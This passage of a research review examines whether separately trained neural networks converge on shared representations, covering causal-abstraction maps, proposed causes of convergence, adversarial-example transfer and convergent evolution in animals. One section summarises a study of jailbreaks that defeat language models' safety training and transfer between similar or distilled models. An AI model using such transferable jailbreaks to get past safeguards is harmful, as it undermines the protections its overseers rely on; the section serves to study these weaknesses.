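Sutter and colleagues used a task in which John and Mary go to the store and the model has to name the person who receives the drink. They proposed a simple algorithm with one variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible map, they could match this algorithm perfectly to untrained Pythia language models, whose weights were random. Under the same approach, a trained and an untrained network would appear to share an algorithm.

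Philosophers have long worried about a similar problem, that under a loose enough definition of computation, every physical system performs every computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts Sutter and colleagues' result but notes that the maps it requires look contrived and must be very complex. This suggests restricting which maps are allowed, but there is no agreed limit on their complexity.

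### What keeps the claim testable

One option is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations of the activation space, and to decide this before looking at the networks. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment with a 410-million-weight Pythia model, rotations and reflections came close to a perfect match only after full training, roughly when the model became good at the task. But some networks may store information in ways that a simple map cannot find, and Sutter and colleagues could not formally justify the restriction. Even their simple maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have been solving part of the task.

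The map should also work on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps worked on new sentences but did badly when those sentences contained new names. A map that had captured how the model tracks names should have worked on those too. For arithmetic, a researcher could fit the map on some pairs of numbers and test it on pairs with different sums.

By the usual baselines, the proposed algorithm should not fit an untrained network or one that uses another procedure. The experiments with random Pythia models fail this check, as does the coset intervention that gave similar results in the wrong kind of network.

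Finally, the description has to be simpler than the network and still account for its behaviour. Wu and colleagues' guarantees are the strictest version of this requirement, because a vague description doesn't let a program skip any checks. A good guarantee strongly supports an explanation, but a poor one doesn't necessarily count against it, since the researchers may have translated the explanation badly. So far, the method has worked only on tiny networks.

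McCracken and colleagues' sine-wave description meets these standards fairly well for modular addition. It has a fixed, simple form, and replacing the first-layer neurons with fitted sine waves preserved accuracy across a wide range of network designs and training settings. They also conjecture that networks will learn cosets or approximate cosets for every group, but they tested only addition and relied on Stander and colleagues' results for rearrangements. Other groups are the obvious next test, provided that researchers define "approximate coset" for each group before training the networks.

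## Why would separate training runs converge, or fail to?

Networks trained on modular addition (adding hours on a clock, for example) mostly use sine waves, but different networks use different frequencies. An explanation of universality should account for both. Researchers have proposed at least five causes of convergence, which lead to different predictions about what networks will share.

### Structure in the data

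The most direct explanation is that the world has regularities that any good predictor must capture. Huh and colleagues rest the Platonic Representation Hypothesis partly on this idea, and Huh and colleagues give a mathematical version for an idealised world of separate events. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations come from nearby moments or from random ones. For one family of training methods, the best solution makes the dot product of the two activation lists equal, up to a constant, to

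log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))].

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If snow appears in 10% of moments, sledges in 2% and both in 1%, they would occur together by chance in 0.2% of moments, so the ratio is 5 and its logarithm is about 1.6. Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one phrase. The pictures then occur together as often as the phrases do, so an image network and a text network end up with the same table of dot products.

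Colours are the best example. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement from how often colours occur together in photographs and another from language models. Both roughly matched how people perceive colours.

The argument fails where pictures and phrases don't correspond one to one. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and a picture can't easily convey a belief in free speech. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" found that more detailed captions brought language models closer to image models, as the argument predicts. But the argument, like the hypothesis itself, concerns only whole layers. It also predicts more agreement than the evidence supports. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated the similarity measures, the trend towards convergence largely survived only in those that compare nearest neighbours.

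### Hard tasks leave fewer solutions

A network that only has to separate day from night could use brightness, the colour of the sky or lit windows. If it also has to name objects and judge distances, fewer representations will work for all of these tasks. Huh and colleagues argue that models converge as they take on more tasks, and among 78 vision models, the more versatile ones were more alike. Cao and Yamins had earlier called the general idea the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have smaller and less varied sets of solutions.

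In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi turn this principle into theorems. They measure a task's difficulty by *m*, the smallest number of neurons in a layer whose nonlinear behaviour the task requires. Suppose a linear transformation maps one network's layer exactly onto the other's, and the same holds for the next layer. If the layer has *d* neurons and the task needs all the precision the first network achieves, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the first network's neurons in that layer match single neurons in the second network. For a layer of 512 neurons and a task that needs 384, at least 75% match.

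The proof is easiest to follow for neurons that set negative values to zero. The output of such a neuron has a kink where its input crosses zero, and the kink carries over into the next layer. A linear transformation can't remove the kink or move it to different inputs, so the other network must have a neuron with a kink in the same place.

A second theorem assumes linear agreement only at the last layer compared. If neither network has redundant neurons, the earlier layers also agree linearly, except for special combinations of weights that are vanishingly rare. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that nobody has established whether real networks lack redundant neurons, or whether training tends to produce the exceptional weights.

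GPT-2 is a difficult case for the theory, which extends to the ordinary neurons in language models. Predicting text is a hard task, yet only 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 Medium had close counterparts across seeds. Perhaps GPT-2 has many redundant neurons, or its layers match too loosely for the theorems to imply much. Yamins and Nayebi also cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made the activity of recurrent networks more similar across seeds but their weights more different. They expected this, because reordering or rescaling neurons, or adding spare ones, can change the weights without changing the computation.

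Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that perform many tasks. A network that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may share little, and limited energy could lead each to use different shortcuts. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) also attributes convergence to varied tasks, but suggests that energy limits could help by removing activity that no task needs.

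### A preference for simple solutions

Even if many solutions work, training may favour some of them. Huh and colleagues suggest that it favours simple ones, partly because developers often penalise large weights and partly because networks seem to favour simple solutions even without a penalty. They add that a large network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, whereas two small networks may each miss it in a different way. But a large network also has more ways to fit the same data, so the argument works only if the preference for simplicity grows with size. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that capacity alone is unlikely to explain convergence, because activations depend on the inputs as well as the model.

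Training can produce agreement between networks that the task doesn't require. The best support for this comes from networks small enough to analyse exactly. A two-layer network that has to output its input unchanged could double every number in the first layer and halve it in the second, or triple it and then divide by three. *Learning the identity* (2026) studies which of these solutions stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, reaches. SGD adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples, which makes its steps noisy. In these models, the noise led networks with different starting weights to characteristic solutions.

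However, the individual layers were often far from the solution most people would call simplest, in which each layer passes its input on unchanged. If "simple" just means whatever training favours, the explanation is circular. Researchers therefore have to choose a measure of simplicity in advance, and the obvious measures can fail. For instance, in the networks that combined rearrangements of five objects, the number of neurons a circuit needs predicted which representations they learned better than the total size of the weights did.

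### Symmetry in the task

Symmetry gives the most precise explanation. Suppose the input is a ring of *n* brightness values and a neuron must give the same output however far the ring turns. Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023), in *Harmonics of Learning*, prove that certain neurons can do this only if their weights form waves around the ring, known as Fourier features. The weights are complex numbers, and in the simplest case the activation depends only on the size of the weighted sum. The proof for a ring has four steps:

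1. Turning the input by one place has the same effect as turning the weights by one place in the other direction.
2. Since the output must not change, the turned weights have to compute the same function as the original ones.
3. For these neurons, that is possible only if the turned weights equal the original ones multiplied by some complex number *c* of size 1. Each weight is therefore *c* times its neighbour.
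4. After *n* places the ring returns to the first weight, so *c*ⁿ = 1. This equation has *n* solutions, one for each whole number of waves from 0 to *n* − 1.

With four values and one wave, the weights are 1, *i*, −1 and −*i*. The squared size of the weighted sum is (x₁ − x₃)² + (x₂ − x₄)², and rotating the ring by one place only swaps the two terms.

The theorem extends to every finite group, with irreducible representations in place of waves. Marchetti and colleagues also trained networks of this kind on pairs of inputs related by an unknown symmetry. They could work out the group's whole multiplication table from the trained weights, even with moderately noisy data.

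The theorem doesn't determine the number of waves for a single neuron. It therefore supports only weak universality, because the task determines the family of features but not which member a neuron learns. The arithmetic networks fit this pattern, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover them because they have ordinary real weights. It also doesn't cover Gabor filters, the best-known universal feature in vision, because their waves fade out away from a centre.

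### Shared ingredients

Networks may also agree because their developers built them in similar ways. GPT, Llama and PaLM all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, as well as on Wikipedia and books. Simon and colleagues note that universal behaviour became more common as the field settled on the same best practices. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim for human-like systems and prefer designs that suit existing hardware. Agreement that arises in these ways is weak evidence about what a differently built network would learn.

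In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks, varying how many training examples each pair shared and, separately, how much their tasks overlapped. Both kinds of overlap were generally associated with more similar representations, and combining them had the strongest effect.

One experiment varied the task but not the data, using images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit. At one extreme, one network learned to name the shape and the other learned to name the digit. At the other extreme, both networks learned to name the shape, digit and colour. This also raised the number of possible answers from 8 or 10 to 800, so the networks' greater similarity in the second case could come from the task being harder as well as shared.

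Image models and language models learn from different kinds of data, yet their representations overlap more than chance predicts, so shared training examples cannot explain all of the similarity between networks. These models may still have similar designs and training methods.

### Why networks diverge

The simplest reason training runs diverge is that several solutions are equally good. On a clock with seven hours, multiplying every number by 2 renumbers the hours but keeps the addition problem the same, and it turns frequency 1 into frequency 2. Neither frequency can be better for the task as a whole, so which one a network learns depends on its starting weights and other chance factors in training. The same is true of any two non-zero frequencies when the number of hours is prime.

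Limited capacity could have a similar effect on rare features. Suppose a layer has room for 1,000 features, and 900 are so useful that every network learns them. If each network fills the remaining 100 places at random from 1,000 equally useful rare features, two networks will share 10 of these on average. They would agree on 91% of their features overall but only 10% of the rare ones. On this account, larger networks should share more of the rare features, because they have room for more of them.

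In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue, more radically, that ordinary training tends to produce disorganised representations even when the network behaves perfectly. Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network draws each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates, so every neuron's activation can also be displayed as a picture.

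One of these networks draws a roughly symmetric skull. Kumar and colleagues used SGD to train a randomly initialized network of the same design to draw the same skull. The two networks produced effectively identical pictures but were very different inside. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled, because things that should be independent affect each other.

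This is good evidence that behaviour doesn't determine representation. It also counts against the idea that SGD finds the simplest solution, since SGD missed an obvious symmetry. But the study compares two ways of making a network, not two SGD runs. Two SGD runs could still be disorganised in similar ways. The networks are also tiny, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that every use of SGD has this effect.

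Their evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3, an early model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong in all three when it involved chickens, ducks and geese. It may have used different mechanisms for the two questions, but the answers alone don't show that it did.

### Experiments that separate the causes

The explanations can all be true at once. To find out how much each contributes, researchers have to change one factor in training and keep the others fixed.

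| Proposed cause | What to change | What the cause predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Structure in the data | Remove one regularity from the training data | Features that depend on it disappear in every architecture |
| Hard tasks | Add tasks for the same inputs | Networks become more alike |
| Preference for simplicity | Change the training noise or the penalty on weights | Networks settle on different solutions |
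| Symmetry | Break the symmetry of the task | Fourier features weaken or disappear |
| Shared ingredients | Use data from another source, or another architecture | Agreement falls |

When Mahner and colleagues compared vision models that differed mainly in architecture, training objective or data, no single factor accounted for universality.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, ran more controlled experiments on how language models represent the numbers 0 to 999. They trained models of about 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of text, and varied the data, the architecture and the optimiser (the rule that updates the weights). They looked for two signs of a feature for a number's last digit. The first was a spike at period 10 in the activations that the model's first step assigns to the numbers, which means that these activations differ on average between numbers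 with different last digits. The second was that a simple linear classifier could read the last digit from the activations. A spike doesn't guarantee this, because the activations for numbers with the same last digit may vary so much that the groups overlap.

The spikes appeared in every system, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the text. Replacing every number in the training text with a random one, drawn to keep the overall frequencies, left the spikes in place, but the classifier then did no better than guessing. The usable feature therefore depends on the context in which numbers appear.

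Convergence also depends on the architecture. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for a transformer and 78 for a modern recurrent network. It stayed at chance for an LSTM, an older recurrent design, although the LSTM had trained on the same text and had a larger spike. Adding connections that let information bypass a layer fixed this. Changing the optimiser left the spikes in place but altered the classifier's score. The spikes alone therefore don't show that these models learned the same thing, as the models shared little more than the frequencies of numbers in the text.

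Fu and colleagues also trained models on addition alone. When the answer needed several tokens, the models had to work out remainders after division by 1,000 and learned circular features. When the answer fitted into one token, several strategies worked, and the representation depended on the optimiser.

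## What do adversarial examples that fool several networks show?

An adversarial example is a photograph changed slightly, often too faintly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives the wrong answer. To make one, researchers work out how each pixel affects the network's error, move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, and repeat, while keeping the change within a fixed limit. A common limit is 8/255, meaning no colour value may move by more than 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

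A picture altered to fool one network often fools others too, which researchers call transfer. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, trace the finding to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. Transfer is surprising because researchers calculate the alteration using only the first network's weights, yet it can also fool networks with a different design and different training pictures.

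An adversarial change made to fool one network presumably works by strengthening or weakening something that network relies on. If a second network relied on unrelated features, the change would affect it little more than random noise would. So if the change misleads both networks, they probably rely on some of the same features.

If the argument holds, it avoids the bias towards recognisable features that weakens much of the other evidence, because a search for adversarial examples exploits whatever the network is sensitive to, including patterns people can't see.

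### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

The best-known version of the argument comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This definition covers more than directions in a layer. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average, so that the feature tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary changes every input, within the limit, to make *y* × *f*(*x*) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

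Many tiny changes can add up to a large one. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature adds them up, giving each a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. An adversary can lower *y* × *f*(*x*) by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, by moving every number 8/255 in the harmful direction. If the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) was 0.4, it is now −0.56, and the feature points to the wrong class. A feature with the same average but a tenth of the total weight would lose only about 0.1 and remain useful.

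Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not. Ilyas and colleagues therefore proposed that networks learn many non-robust features, that these are real patterns in the data, and that different networks learn similar ones. Their main experiment tested whether such features are enough to classify ordinary pictures:

1. They trained a network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.
2. They chose a wrong class for each training picture, either at random or by a fixed rule, and altered the picture slightly so that the network gave that answer.
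3. They relabelled the picture with the wrong class. A person would see a dog labelled "frog".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures only.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
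| Altered, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The fixed rule is the harder test because, if every dog has the label "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will wrongly call every dog in the test a frog. The 43.7% must therefore come mostly from the faint changes that made dogs resemble frogs to the first network. Those changes evidently share something with real frogs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

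Ilyas and colleagues also connected this result to transfer. They used a ResNet-50 to alter pictures, then trained networks of five other designs on them. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are a small sample, but the pattern is what we would expect if the same features were responsible for both.

Two replies in the journal Distill offered other explanations for the accuracy. Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that when the labels were random, faint traces of robust features in the alterations could account for at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%. This objection applies less to labels chosen by the fixed rule, because the strong visible features then point to the wrong answer.

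The other reply, Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), matters more for universality. Wallace trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did well on the ordinary test. He treats the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors. This resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. The new network may therefore have partly copied the first one, which would make its success weaker evidence of what it would have learned independently.

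### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful features. He trained a target network and ten others of the same design from different random weights, then looked for input changes that made the target give a chosen wrong answer while the other ten still gave the right one. With changes limited to 8/255, these examples fooled the target 98.6% of the time but produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for examples made in the usual way.

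Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with the fixed rule. A network trained on the usual adversarial examples reached 23.7% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, while one trained on his special examples reached 2.5%. The second network gave the label required by the rule 75.9% of the time, so it had learned the visible content with the wrong labels.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that Nakkiran's result strengthens the connection between features and transfer. The second point is good, because Nakkiran selected the examples only for failing to transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. So an adversarial example that transfers probably does exploit something that several networks learn from the data, but one tested on only one network could be a quirk of that network.

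Crawford and colleagues also found that when they slightly shifted, rotated or recoloured ordinary adversarial examples, the network still gave the wrong answer 95% of the time. With examples designed not to transfer, it went back to the right answer in 86% of cases. When the adversarial change was limited to 3/255, about 40% of successful examples hardly affected four other networks trained from different seeds. At a limit of 8/255, that share fell to 0.2%. Exploiting the quirks of a single network therefore seems to take smaller changes than exploiting shared features.

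The shared features may be specific to one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built pictures that contained only the non-robust features of a network trained on labels. They trained new networks on these pictures using different methods, and compared each network's accuracy with what the same method achieves on natural pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, training on labels reached 65% of that accuracy. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, reached 14%, and contrastive learning, which learns to recognise altered copies of the same picture, reached 7%. With robust features, all three methods reached between 78% and 88%.

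Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods. This is evidence against non-robust features being universal across training objectives. But the experiment only used features from a network trained on labels, which gives training on labels an advantage. Networks trained without labels may share non-robust features of their own.

### How overlapping features can produce transfer

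None of this explains why one change to an input fools a network and another doesn't. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation based on superposition, in which features have overlapping directions. Because of the overlap, an input change that affects one feature also affects the network's reading of others.

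Suppose an input contains four numbers measuring the evidence for classes A, B, C and D, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A network has to pass these numbers through a layer with two dimensions. It represents A and C as opposite directions, and B and D as opposite directions, with the two pairs at right angles. Its score for A is then A's evidence minus C's, and its score for B is B's evidence minus D's.

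An adversary who wants to turn A into B has to increase B's lead over A, which is (B − D) − (A − C) = B + C − A − D. The most efficient way is to raise B and C and lower A and D by equal amounts:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Evidence after | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Network's score before | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Network's score after | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

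After the change, A still has the most evidence, but the network outputs B. Half of the effect comes from C and D, which are irrelevant to the choice between A and B. If the layer had four dimensions, each score could equal the evidence for its class, and this change would not fool the network.

In general, Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best change to input number *i* is proportional to

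vᵢ · (w_B − w_A),

where vᵢ is the direction that the network gives to that number, and w_A and w_B are the directions along which it reads off classes A and B. The formula contains only dot products, which stay the same when every direction rotates together. Two networks whose features differ only by a rotation therefore have exactly the same best changes, even if no neuron in one resembles any neuron in the other.

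A different arrangement of the same features can block transfer completely. Suppose a second network makes A and D opposite and B and C opposite. Its score for A is A's evidence minus D's, which is 0.7 before the change and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 after it. Its score for B stays at 0.4. The change that fooled the first network has no effect on the second, although both represent the same four features.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on artificial data of the same kind. The adversarial changes that a standard search found were very close to the predicted ones, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. They then varied which classes tended to occur together in the data, and measured transfer between networks that differed only in their random seed:

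| Correlations in the data | Effect on the directions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Global: the classes form a ring, and neighbours often occur together | Their order around the circle is fixed | 98% |
| Paired: each class often occurs with one partner | Partners are at right angles, and the rest is free | 33% |
| None | Many arrangements work equally well | 5% |

The networks in all three conditions had to represent the same classes, and all were more than 95% accurate. The conditions differed in how far the data determined the arrangement of the features. Transfer between these networks is therefore evidence that they share an arrangement, and networks with all their features in common could still have a transfer rate of 5%.

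The evidence from real pictures is less complete. Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions predicted how an adversarial change would affect the eight classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Networks trained from different random seeds had similar patterns of overlap, as they would need to for adversarial examples to transfer between them. But these tests covered the directions for the final classes, not the many features in earlier layers.

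Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. One of Nakkiran's examples fits the claim that it isn't necessary. He trained a network to tell almost entirely black pictures from almost entirely white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule could have classified the pictures correctly even after very large changes, but the network had fitted the wrong labels so closely that tiny changes fooled it.

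### Transfer without matching activations

Transfer doesn't require similar activations either. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that compute the same function but whose activations differ by a reversible linear transformation, such as a rotation. Every change to the input affects both outputs equally, so every adversarial example transfers.

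In their example, the features still correspond once someone undoes the transformation. But the reasoning applies to any two networks that compute the same function, even with different features or circuits. Transfer, like similar accuracy, describes how networks behave, in this case whether they respond alike to certain inputs. It is a more demanding test than accuracy because ordinary test sets don't include such unusual inputs.

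Gupta and colleagues also changed a layer's activations directly instead of changing the picture. If one network's layer is a randomly rotated version of another's, a change designed for the first is as likely to push the second's output the wrong way as the right way. With 512 dimensions, the effect in either direction averages about 3.5% of its original size. In ten image classifiers that differed only in seed, changes to the pictures transferred well, but changes to the activations mostly did not. An early layer was a partial exception, where the networks may have diverged less. These results are good evidence that the networks don't use the same coordinates, but they leave open whether the networks' features would match after a rotation.

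### Which networks fool each other

Transfer depends strongly on what the networks have in common, whereas if it came from features that every good network learns, it should be common even between networks with different histories. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 networks to recognise manipulated pictures of faces. They combined six designs, two kinds of earlier training and five sets of training pictures, so they could compare pairs of networks that differed in only one respect.

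With one method of making adversarial examples, sharing a design raised transfer between detectors by 22 percentage points. With another, sharing the earlier training raised it by 21 points and sharing the training pictures raised it by 19. Average transfer between different detectors was only 7% with the first method and 20% with the second. The rate was 64% when the researchers counted a picture as a success if any of many source networks produced a version that fooled the target, even after excluding sources that shared the target's design or full training set, but a high figure obtained this way mostly reflects the number of attempts.

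Allowing larger changes to a picture can also inflate transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that large changes may damage the picture enough to confuse any network. With a limit of 4/255, examples made by a simple method fooled their source network every time, but they fooled three ordinary networks of other designs only 2.8% of the time on average. Nakkiran's 52.1% was for networks of the same design that differed only in seed, with smaller pictures and a higher limit. This suggests that many of the shared sensitivities are specific to a design and its training rather than common to image recognition in general.

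Networks trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, have more in common than ordinary networks do. Wang and colleagues tested four such networks of different designs and found that examples made to fool one fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average. But these networks are also hard to fool directly, and the transferred examples succeeded 10% to 32% as often as direct attacks on the same target. The networks were also sensitive to similar parts of each picture, while ordinary networks showed almost no agreement. Sharing a design was not enough for examples to transfer well, since those made with an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time.

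Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found the same tendency in a larger set of networks. Their adversarially trained targets correctly classified 48% of the examples made with ordinary networks, but only 13% of those made with other adversarially trained networks. They used a high perturbation limit of 16/255 and included pictures that the targets would have got wrong anyway. Including those pictures can't explain the gap, because the targets were the same in both cases.

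These results make sense if adversarial training rules out many non-robust features and leaves networks with fewer ways to solve the task. They support convergence under adversarial training, but most of the evidence for universality concerns ordinary networks, and these results don't show that those networks share the same features.

Comparing transfer directly with internal similarity has been less informative. Klause and Bunzel compared whole layers of many convolutional networks using centered kernel alignment. They could predict transfer well for some ways of making adversarial examples, but the results varied between subsets of their data. The similarity scores also covered a narrow range, from 0.32 to 0.57, which makes any relationship with transfer hard to detect.

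### Jailbreaks in language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a language model's safety training, and some jailbreaks work on several models. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 models from three families. They measured internal similarity by neighbour overlap, using harmless prompts so that the models' refusals would not affect the score. Transfer tended to be more predictable between similar models, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. But some pairs with low similarity showed strong transfer, so a shared jailbreak is not a reliable sign of similar representations.

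The researchers then trained some models to imitate another model's answers to harmless requests, which raised both internal similarity and transfer. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the models themselves. But imitation changes behaviour as well as representations, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the extra transfer. It does show that distillation can produce shared weaknesses, so transfer between a model and its imitator would be poor evidence that separately trained models converge.

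Researchers could test whether particular shared features cause transfer by matching the features of two image classifiers on ordinary photographs, then applying an adversarial change that fools both. If they do, the change should shift matched features in the same way in both networks, and reversing those shifts should restore the right answers. As a baseline, researchers could use changes of the same size that fool only one network, like Nakkiran's. Training the networks on separate collections of photographs, with neither learning from the other's outputs, would rule out copying and shared examples as the cause.

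## What does convergent evolution in animals teach about networks?

When two networks share a weakness, one may have copied it from the other, or each may have learned it separately. Biologists face the same ambiguity when two species share a trait, and have developed terms and statistical methods to deal with it.

### Inherited and independent similarity

Homology is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. A human arm and a bat's wing have the same bones in the same order because both descend from the forelimb of an early four-limbed animal. Convergence is similarity that arose separately, in lineages whose common ancestor lacked the trait. Bird and bat wings are convergent as wings, since their last common ancestor couldn't fly, but homologous as forelimbs. Whether a similarity is called homologous or convergent depends on the level of description, as it does for networks that share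 an algorithm but not a circuit.

Two other terms cover intermediate cases. In parallelism, lineages start from a similar state and change in the same way, often through the same genes. For example, sticklebacks in many separate lakes lost their pelvic spines through changes that stop the gene Pitx1 from working in the pelvis. In deep homology, different organs develop using the same inherited genes. In 1995 Halder, Callaerts and Gehring activated the mouse version of an eye-development gene, Pax6, in the legs and wings of fruit flies. The flies grew extra eyes there, with many facets like normal fly eyes.

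### Camera eyes

Octopuses and vertebrates both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a sheet of light-sensitive cells. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only simple light-sensitive organs. In both fish and squid, the lens is denser towards the centre, which corrects the blur that a ball of uniform material would produce. The two groups reached this same solution with different main lens proteins.

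The neural parts are much less alike. In vertebrates, the light-sensitive cells lie behind the other neurons of the retina, and the nerve fibres leave through a hole that causes a blind spot. In octopuses, the light-sensitive cells face the light and the fibres leave from behind, so they have no blind spot. The vertebrate retina also has several layers of neurons that do a lot of the processing octopuses do mostly in the brain.

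Only the optics recur here, not the wiring or any particular neural feature. The eyes also did not evolve completely independently, since Pax6 helps build both.

### Motion detectors in flies and mice

Motion detection is a closer parallel to a network's circuit. To detect motion, an animal has to compare the light at two points at different times. If a spot of light passes point A and reaches point B 50 milliseconds later, a cell can detect the motion by delaying the signal from A by 50 milliseconds and multiplying it by the signal from B. The two signals coincide, so the response is strong. When the spot moves from B to A, the delayed signal arrives 100 milliseconds after the signal from B, so the response is weak. Another design delays the signal from B and uses it to cancel the signal from A, which suppresses the response to motion in the wrong direction. *Comparisons between the ON-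 and OFF-edge motion pathways in the Drosophila brain* describes how researchers separately found evidence for delay-and-compare circuits in beetles, flies and rabbits.

Some of this agreement was inevitable. Chen, Gish and colleagues explain in *Direct comparison reveals algorithmic similarities in fly and mouse visual motion detection* (2023) that a weighted sum of the inputs, averaged over time, is the same for both directions of motion. Every motion detector of this kind therefore needs a nonlinear step, such as multiplication or a threshold, and finding such a step in both species only confirms that both detect motion.

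Other parallels are more informative because the task doesn't require them. Flies and mice both process brightening and darkening in separate channels, and both compute the direction of motion within each channel. Soon after this stage, the two systems differ, according to the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research's *Surprising similarity in fly and mouse motion vision* (2015). The fly pools motion signals over a large area and uses them to steer, while the mouse sends signals from small areas to higher brain regions. Alexander Borst and Moritz Helmstaedter, who compared the two, left open whether the circuit came from a common ancestor. Chen and colleagues consider a common ancestral circuit extremely unlikely.

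Chen and colleagues then compared the cells directly. They showed mouse retinas a set of moving and flickering patterns and compared the responses of starburst amacrine cells, the first cells there to signal direction, with those of the fly's T4 cells to similar patterns. The two types have different shapes and use different chemical signals. Four aspects of their responses were similar:

- Both weight light in a similar way across space and time. The cosine between the two patterns of weights was about 0.7, although the researchers chose the scaling and position that gave the best match, which raises the score.
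- Both respond most to changes at nearby points that follow each other quickly.
- Both prefer similar ranges of stripe width and speed.
- In both, adding stripes that move the wrong way to stripes that move the right way lowers the response, even though it doubles the contrast.

The last similarity is the most interesting because a common model of these cells predicts the opposite. However, Chen and colleagues think the mechanism behind it probably differs between the two animals. They also found that when a light bar was followed by a dark bar next to it in the cell's preferred direction, the mouse cells responded strongly and the fly cells did not. So both animals have the same feature, a signal for motion in one direction, and share much of the computation, but their wiring is only broadly similar.

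Borst and Helmstaedter had described both animals as sorting motion into four directions. The more recent *Populations of local direction–selective cells encode global motion patterns generated by self-motion* weakens this parallel, because it found that the fly's cells fall into six groups, which match the six-sided layout of its eye. It also found a new parallel in how the cells are arranged, which in both animals represents the patterns of motion that the animal sees when it moves. These patterns differ between the species, perhaps because one flies and the other walks.

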